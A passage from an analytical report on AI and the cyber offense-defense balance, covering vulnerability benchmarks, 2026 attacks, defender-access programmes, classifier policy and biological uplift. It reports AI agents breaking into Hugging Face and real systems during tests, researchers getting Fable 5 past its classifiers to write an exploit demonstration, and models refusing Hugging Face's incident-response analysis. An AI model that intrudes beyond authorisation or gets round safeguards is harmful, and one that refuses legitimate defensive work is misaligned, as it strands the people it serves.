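| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five agents built by the researchers | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

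The first three agents are commercial programming products, and all were better at defense. The researchers' own five agents were about equally good at both. The underlying models can't explain the whole difference, because one of the researchers' agents ran on the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude Code, though with step-by-step reasoning turned on. That agent had the highest exploit score of all, 67.5%, but patched at most 60% of the flaws. The researchers' agents could only type commands, while the commercial products came with tools for reading and editing code. Whoever builds a product on a model can therefore tilt the product toward defense without retraining the model.

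The patching scores are much higher than the 15% that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, achieved in Anthropic's test, but the scoring standards differed. Anthropic counted a patch only if it was equivalent to a human programmer's, while Zhang and colleagues counted any patch that stopped one particular attack and passed the tests. Such a patch could still allow a slightly different attack. Many of the BountyBench flaws are also missing checks like Lunary's, which may be easier to repair than the memory errors in Anthropic's test.

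EVMbench makes the same comparison for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes it as a set of 120 known flaws, with separate tests of finding, patching and exploiting them. A patch passes if the contract's original tests still succeed and the attack no longer does. An exploit has to change the balances on a private copy of the Ethereum network. EVMbench's creators tested eight models and also concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck, more than patching or exploiting them.

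If finding flaws is the bottleneck, a model that finds more of them helps both attackers and defenders, and the advantage goes to whoever acts on a flaw first. The software's maker often has a good chance of acting first, because AI can also write the patch. Its customers have a harder time, because they can't start installing the patch until it is released, and attackers can read it then too.

### AI that repairs software

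DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025, required systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted in widely used open-source programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

That is cheap compared with many of the bounties in BountyBench, and the contest resembled ordinary maintenance more than most benchmarks do. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that maintainers have missed for years. The 80% patching rate also covers only the flaws the systems found, which were probably among the easier ones.

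Google and OpenAI have built their own repair tools. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers reviewed every patch first. OpenAI introduced a similar agent, Aardvark, the same month. It reads a project's code, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated copy, and proposes a patch for a person to approve. In OpenAI's tests it found 92% of the known and planted flaws.

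Neither company's figures show how many patches failed or how long users took to install the ones that worked.

### Reasons to expect an advantage for either side

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for an advantage to each side in computer security and considered how AI might affect them. Some of these arguments seem to contradict each other. For example, attackers need only one success, but they also have to get through every defense.

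Both can be true because attackers choose among many targets, and each target may have several layers of protection. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any one hospital. Across 100 hospitals, the chance of getting into at least one is 63%. Now suppose one hospital has four layers of protection and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each, which gives a 6% chance of getting through all four. If AI raises the attacker's chance at each layer to 90%, the overall chance rises to 66%. If AI instead helps the hospital lower the chance at each layer to 25%, the overall chance falls to 0.4%. Because these chances multiply, small improvements at every layer make a large difference for either side.

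Lohn also argues that defenders have an advantage because they can shape their own networks, monitor them and recover from damage, and because they outnumber attackers. But attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal, while defenders have to keep their systems running and deal with more bureaucracy. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer for the whole field.

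A summary of the review from Lohn's research center at Georgetown University, CSET, is more specific about when defenders would gain more. AI would have to reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them, and they would have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and new methods of attack. They could then benefit from their ability to slow intruders down. AI also creates work for defenders, because it makes networks larger and more complex and AI systems have their own weaknesses.

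*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. Early antivirus programs recognized known malicious files by their contents. By 2018, up to 94% of the malicious programs that defenders discovered could change their own code, so security companies came to rely on machine learning to spot them.

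Withers sees three reasons why this could reverse. One is that the strongest AI is expensive to run for long, whereas older security software needed little computing power. Suppose a thorough check costs $100 per system, and one system in 50 has a serious weakness. A hospital group with 5,000 systems would have to spend $500,000 to check them all, while an attacker would spend about $5,000 on average to find one way in.

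This argument works less well for shared software. If 10,000 hospitals use the same library, its maintainers can check it once for $100, which comes to one cent per hospital. Each hospital would still need to check its own passwords, settings and old machines.

Withers also worries that AI could automate whole attacks. Sophisticated attacks used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which may be one reason hacking played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. His remaining reason is that an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can use an AI that is too unreliable for a hospital.

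### Is defense an organizational problem?

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, senior official Dave Chismon develops the point about mistakes. "Agentically" refers to AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps without constant instruction. Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political.

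An attacker's AI gets a signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malicious program reports back. It can try thousands of times and lose little when it fails. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's view that defenders often have no such signal. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they were trying to prevent. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can."

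Many of the obstacles defenders face are organizational rather than technical. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) lists getting the money to replace an aging server, finding a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. At a hospital, for example, security competes with patients' needs for money and attention, while attackers can concentrate on breaking in.

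The argument that AI helps defenders starts with the people who write the software, because they own the code and can test a patch on a copy before anyone depends on it. BountyBench's patch task shows that they can tell whether a patch worked almost as clearly as an attacker can tell whether an exploit worked, since the attack should fail and the tests should pass. If a patch fails, they can try again, much as an attacker can after a failed exploit.

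Software makers can also remove whole classes of flaws. Google has written a growing share of new Android code in languages that prevent most memory errors. Such errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mostly without anyone rewriting the old code. AI could reduce the work of converting that old code. The AI agent CodeMender has added automatic limits on memory access to parts of libwebp, an image library that attackers once exploited to break into iPhones.

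*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents joint work with the NCSC on how AI could help defenders, for instance by hardening systems and detecting threats. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

Chismon's argument applies mainly to people who run software, and the opposing argument mainly to people who write it, so the two are easier to reconcile than they seem. A browser maker can let an AI try a hundred patches overnight, but a hospital can't let it try a hundred firewall rules on the network that connects its operating rooms.

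Hospitals can still automate some of the work. Martin reports that the NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Updating a single office computer with a recent backup does well on all five, while changing a rule for the whole network does badly on most. Chismon suggests organizations start with tasks such as summarizing reports of new threats, and considers safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem.

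### What happened in 2026

The evidence from early 2026 is mostly about capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The index mostly measures exploitation, and only one benchmark is specifically about defense, so it can't show whether defensive skills improved as much.

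Epoch AI was less sure about AI's effect on finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded across 21 major organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with a surge in spending on finding vulnerabilities, including up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding.

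The experience of curl, a data-transfer library, suggests that other AI tools might have found many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Curl's maintainers had already used several such tools on the code, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

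Software developers kept fixing more flaws through the autumn. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in early November that big software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. But experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

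Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements are compatible because most of these attackers were not using the newly discovered flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. A typical example was a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but an AI can find in minutes.

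The attackers paired cheap open-weight models, or access from illegal resellers, with software that security professionals had built to test their own defenses. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The resulting agents search more thoroughly than people do and adjust quickly after a failure. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

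So the summer's repairs did little against the autumn's attacks. A thousand Linux patches don't protect a hospital that has left a working password on a public website. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also accidentally got into real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic methods such as trying passwords or keys that somebody had exposed.

A test in December suggests that basic precautions may not be enough for much longer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger protections than the one Mythos Preview was the first to defeat in April. Its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

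*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching. In a real company, staff might notice the agent during those five hours and cut it off, especially if it were as noisy as those the NCSC has seen. The test shows that good settings alone no longer keep such a model out. How much protection a competent security team would add is still unknown.

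### Japan's breach reports

Japan has the most striking numbers. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) shows a sharp increase in the daily average number of incidents of unauthorized access to personal data that businesses reported to the national privacy regulator.

| Period | Reported incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
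| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The rate of attacks had tripled by September and then rose fivefold within weeks. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The timing fits the NCSC's account of events in Britain.

The number of break-ins may have risen less than the number of reports. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) cites a survey that found a surge in breaches through outside suppliers, such as companies that send email for others. If attackers break into one supplier with 200 business customers, all 200 may have to report an incident. The total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, also counts many people more than once. But the figures leave out banks and telecommunications companies, so the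 true totals could be higher.

### What attack counts leave out

Breach reports cover only successful attacks that somebody noticed. When a patch or an alert employee stops an attack, there is usually nothing to report. A rare exception came in July 2025, when Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google could count this as a prevented attack only because it had separate intelligence about the attackers' plans.

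Unless we know how many attacks failed, we can't tell whether a rise in breaches means that defenses got worse or that attackers tried more often. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a month and 5% succeed, causing 50 breaches. A year later, they use AI to make 10,000 attempts in a month, but defenders have improved and only 2% succeed. Breaches have quadrupled to 200, even though each attempt is less than half as likely to work.

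The offense-defense balance depends on cost, so a drop in attackers' success rate doesn't necessarily mean that defenders are winning. If AI has cut the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $50, but a successful break-in now takes 50 attempts instead of 20, the attackers' cost per break-in has still fallen from $20,000 to $2,500. Unless the defenders' costs have fallen just as much, the balance has moved toward offense.

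The number of patches is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. A thousand Linux repairs in a month prevent many attacks only if attackers would soon have found the same flaws. The patches may even help attackers for a while, since each one can show them a flaw that some users haven't yet fixed.

Nobody has good figures for the costs. Lohn mentions estimates of the price of an offensive operation that differ by a factor of a million. Researchers could learn more by putting decoy computers on the internet and keeping their security the same from year to year. Any rise in break-ins would then have to come from more attempts or better ones. The AI Security Institute could also rerun Zero Energy with a security team on duty, both with and without AI help, and compare what each side spends before the attackers take over the network.

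## Does giving defenders the strongest models first work?

Attackers can often start using new AI sooner than defenders can. Differential access could make up for this by giving defenders a better model or an earlier start. Anthropic and OpenAI tried it on a large scale in 2026. Companies that could repair their own software seem to have gained the most. Most flaws Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch in November.

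### Who should get access, and to what?

A developer can restrict access more tightly as its models become more dangerous. It can promote a modest model to all defenders, for example by publishing the parameters or paying people to adopt it. It can give vetted users more access to a stronger model than the public gets. It can withhold the most dangerous models by default and give access only to a few chosen defenders. In one strict version of this last approach, a government would keep the model to itself and use it to run practice attacks on power companies and hospitals, which would learn where they were weak without having access to the model.

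A developer should judge a model's danger by its strongest security skill rather than its average, because a model that can write working exploits is useful to an attacker who needs one, even if it is poor at exploring networks.

The choice of recipients depends on how much damage a break-in at an organization would cause, and on whether its staff can use the model well and protect it from theft. Makers of operating systems are strong candidates on both counts. A water utility may matter just as much but have nobody free to run an AI agent, so it would also need money, training or an outside firm. An independent researcher can find flaws in widely used software, even though few people depend on the researcher's own computers.

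Vetting people is necessary because most offensive skills have a close defensive counterpart, so a developer can rarely provide the defensive skill alone.

| An attacker uses the skill to | A defender uses it to |
|---|---|
| Research a target before breaking in | Track threats and learn what the organization has exposed |
| Write malicious software | Write and automate security tools |
| Run hacking tools | Run and configure security tools |
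| Stay hidden during and after a break-in | Detect intruders and respond to them |
| Find and exploit flaws, or trick employees | Write safer software and fix flaws and bad settings |

The skills that attackers and defenders need overlap almost entirely when it comes to finding flaws, but less in some other areas. Hiding from a security team and catching an intruder require similar knowledge, but a tool that sorts a hospital's security alerts does little to help an attacker avoid triggering them.

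### A few partners or thousands of users

Anthropic started with fairly strict limits on access. On April 7, 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to start work first. The model had already found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it.

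In June Anthropic widened the program, choosing partners whose failure would hurt many people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments after organizations spent two months lobbying for it.

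A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguard classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, lacks the cyber safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. This let Anthropic sell the model's other skills to everyone without waiting until the hacking skills were safe to release.

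OpenAI began with a wider group. In February it had started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for whole teams. The program also had an invitation-only tier for advanced research and $10 million in credits, according to daily.dev's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*.

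On April 14, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive work and less likely to refuse it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the company was extending its cyber defense program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do toward checking who uses them.

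Giving more defenders access also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one break-in is about 5% per year. With 5,000, it is over 99%. A stolen account is less serious than a stolen model because the developer can shut off the account, but the attacker may already have what they wanted. OpenAI required approved users to use phishing-resistant login methods from June 1, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

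The two companies' programs have since become more alike. OpenAI restricted its next security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a smaller group. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview on May 7, while most verified defenders were to keep using ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders in August, days after delaying a stronger model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. Anthropic widened access in October, when it opened its Mythos models to individuals who could prove their identity and describe their security work.

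### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

According to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Both companies could start repairs immediately because the flaws were in their own code.

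Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a count of what happens to the findings. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
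| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Not every report went through every stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside review. Some maintainers had asked for this.

By November 2, maintainers had patched 12.4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That was about double the share on May 22, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports. But over those 164 days, the totals grew by about 3,500 reports and only 532 patches, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

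Some of these reports are recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws by November, more than five months later.

The true share of flaws patched could be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Many of the reports were also duplicates of one another, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company stopped counting those in November. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if no hospital has installed it.

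Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it reports. Someone at an outside firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write it up. More reviewers would shorten that queue, but the reports would pile up with the maintainers. By May, several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. So for open-source software, the benefit now depends on how fast people can repair flaws, and a model that found twice as many would add little.

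Companies have patched their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers averaged about three a day between May and November. The flaws may differ in difficulty, but companies can also assign employees to fix them, whereas many maintainers are volunteers who have to work through a stranger's report in their spare time.

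Inaccurate reports also take up that time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into the project. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, although Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary. It also listed 247 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, probably because somebody else had found it. An attacker could find the same flaws, which is a good reason to hurry.

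Anthropic has started to fund fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million in August for groups that patch open-source programs or try to make them resistant to whole classes of attack. But the $35 million is in credits for using Claude. Of the roughly $139 million in the two announcements, only the original $4 million was cash that could pay a maintainer's salary. The credits will help to the extent that AI can take over checking reports and writing patches that maintainers will accept.

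### Where the classifiers draw the line

People outside these programs get only what the classifiers let through. Fable 5's classifiers target exploit-writing and other steps of a break-in, such as exploring a network and moving between machines. They also block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably benign, so that a disguised attack has to look very innocent to get past. The company made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

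When attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks come from legitimate users. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 security requests come from attackers, and that the classifier blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It then blocks about 52 requests, about 50 of them from legitimate users. Making the classifier stricter might stop a few more attackers, but it might also block dozens more defenders.

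Claude Opus 5 has narrower restrictions than Fable 5. Anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Its classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine instructions that customers usually receive. They also block exploit-writing and penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to test its security. Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to block requests about 85% less often than Fable 5's do. The Opus 5 system card describes permission to search source code as the only difference between the two models' safeguards, so most of the requests Fable 5 blocked were apparently source code searches.

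The reasoning is that people who maintain a program have its source code, whereas someone attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. This works fairly well for commercial software, but it does nothing to stop attackers from searching open-source code, which anyone can download. It also hinders some defenders. A hospital that wants to check the software in its infusion pumps will usually have only the compiled program, because the manufacturer keeps the source code.

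OpenAI instead allows or blocks the same task depending on who asks. GPT-5.4-Cyber can analyze compiled programs for vetted users, but even they may not use it to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or break into other people's systems without authorization. Authorization is hard to check because a model can't determine who owns a network. A hired tester may type the same commands as an intruder, and the only difference is that the tester has a contract permitting the work.

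Disagreement over these lines can interrupt defenders' access to the models, as it did in June. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone, including the defenders who relied on Mythos 5. Some American organizations regained access after two weeks, and the public got Fable 5 back on July 1.

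Anthropic then gave the same problem to other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming and debugging more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, defenders lost access and faced new interruptions because of a skill that attackers could already get from other models.

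### Refused during an attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team asked leading commercial models to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

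The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. Within hours they had reconstructed what the agents did, a job that would normally have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen passwords in the log on their own systems.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that the refusals occurred because "analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one" (*Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The programmer Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. Hugging Face drew a more limited conclusion. It did not object to safeguards on commercial models, but advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

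Verification could also have solved this problem if Hugging Face had completed it beforehand. Anthropic's program for security professionals now covers responding to break-ins, and the company tries to answer applications for its basic tier within two days. But the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so a team that applied after the alarm went off might have been approved only on Monday, when the intruders were already in several clusters of machines.

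### Defenders without a security team

Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency. Most hospitals lack such engineers, and the access programs were not designed mainly for hospitals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that have applied since October.

- **Defense Access** covers responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software and checking reported flaws. Organizations and individuals can apply if they have a paid plan, proof of identity and security work to describe.
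- **Red Team Access** adds exploit-writing and authorized break-ins. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they need background checks and evidence such as professional certifications or a recent test report. The target for a decision is two weeks, but reviews have been taking longer.
- **Specialized Access** is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls, with up to 25 users. The US government takes part in the reviews, and Glasswing members moved into this tier.

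A small hospital could qualify for Defense Access, but only if somebody there does security work and has time to use the model. Looser rules would not help small organizations much because they lack staff, and stricter rules would make things worse for them. They also have little chance when competing for special treatment. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, since a security company with early access to their models can offer its customers something that its competitors can't.

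It may be better to reach such a hospital through the companies that already protect it. In August, Anthropic began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products. The hospital would receive a suggested patch or an alert, but could not ask the model for an exploit. This removes most of the danger of letting strangers query the model directly, and one firm can serve hundreds of hospitals. The safeguard is weaker when the product returns a list of flaws, because that list would be just as useful to someone who had scanned another company's code.

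### How long does the head start last?

The advantage ends when attackers can get a model good enough for their purposes. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic expected skills like those of its Mythos models to be widely accessible "within months." Events since Glasswing began on April 7 suggest this forecast was about right, though some skills spread faster than others.

| Event in 2026 | Days after Glasswing began |
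|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | About 16 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, with cyber requests blocked | 63 |
| Anthropic releases Opus 5, which may search source code for flaws | 108 |
| Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to verified individuals | 182 |

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on some security tests but was much weaker at writing exploits. Once Opus 5 came out, anyone could search source code for flaws nearly as well as with Mythos 5, so Glasswing's partners led in that skill for at most three and a half months. Their lead in writing exploits lasted longer, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic kept blocking the public from using their models for it.

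Open-weight models matter more in the long run, because these controls don't apply to them, and Chinese companies make the best ones. Amodei estimates that the American lead in AI generally is 6 to 12 months. If the lead in hacking is the same, which it may not be, an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws in the Amazon report and GLM-5.2's work for Hugging Face show that Chinese models are useful in security, but neither task was hard enough to show how far behind they are.

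The length of the lead may also depend on distillation, which means training a model to reproduce a stronger model's outputs. A rival can do this by sending a leading model a huge number of questions and collecting the answers. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to distill Claude. When Fable 5's classifiers detect such an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public gives rivals fewer examples of hacking to train on, but they can still collect Fable 5's answers about programming, and programming skill carries over to exploits.

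Governments disagree about how much distillation matters. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It also quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Blocking distillation could add months to the defenders' lead if the official is right, but it will add much less if the developers are already learning mostly from their own research.

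A lead of three and a half months is usually long enough to fix a single flaw. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If an organization then takes 32 days to install the patch, as in Verizon's figures, the repair takes about six and a half weeks in total.

There are more flaws than open-source maintainers can quickly patch. At their pace between May and November, they would patch about 350 of Anthropic's findings in 108 days and about 1,200 in a year, less than a quarter of those already reported. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because AI lets attackers exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

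The number of repairs made before the lead runs out is the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. Doubling the rate therefore does as much good as doubling the lead, and Anthropic has much more control over the rate, which it can raise by paying maintainers or sending ready-to-use patches, than over when a competitor catches up. The order of repairs also matters. If maintainers can fix only 350 flaws in time, they should fix the ones that attackers could use against the most people. Claude makes those harder to identify because it rates too many flaws as serious.

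### Does one company's restraint matter?

As with slowing down alone, withholding a model works only until a competitor releases something as useful without restrictions. Suppose each of n competitors is equally likely to do so at any time in the next 12 months, independently of the others. The average wait for the first release, in months, is then

$$\frac{12}{n+1}$$

That gives six months with one competitor, three months with three and two months with five. Each additional competitor makes restraint less useful, even if most are as careful as Anthropic.

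OpenAI, the closest competitor, has also been careful so far. It released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Glasswing began, but it kept the classifiers on for ordinary users and reserved its most permissive version for a small group. It delayed the release of Astra when the model turned out to be dangerous. As long as every company with such models restricts them, an attacker has to fool a classifier, pass an identity check or steal an account. Those obstacles won't stop every attacker, but they slow attackers down and give the companies a chance to notice them.

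Restricting access also helps more against some attacks than others. Keeping criminals from using Mythos 5 to write exploits makes it harder for them to break into well-maintained systems, but it did not help the victims of the autumn's attacks in Britain, because those attackers did not need the best model.

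## Can AI protect against biological attack without helping the attacker?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries more about biological attacks than cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are much less likely to kill large numbers of people, and he sees at least some hope that defenders can keep up with AI-led attacks if they invest enough. In biology, he expects attackers to keep an advantage for now. A contagious germ spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and distribute that to huge numbers of people before most of the damage is done.

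Faster science only partly solves this. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, so designing it faster with AI would have saved only a few days. American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of the time in between, and the vaccine then still had to reach people.

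### How much does AI help a would-be attacker?

So far the main protection has been that few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. Amodei thinks people with the skill may even be less likely to have the wish, since a trained virologist usually has a career and a stable life to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it could not make a contagious weapon. Amodei fears that AI will give a virologist's skill to people who want to use a biological weapon but cannot make one.

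According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

The best test of those models in a real laboratory found that they helped much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through standard techniques that together resemble making a virus from scratch. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the group with AI, 5.2%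 completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

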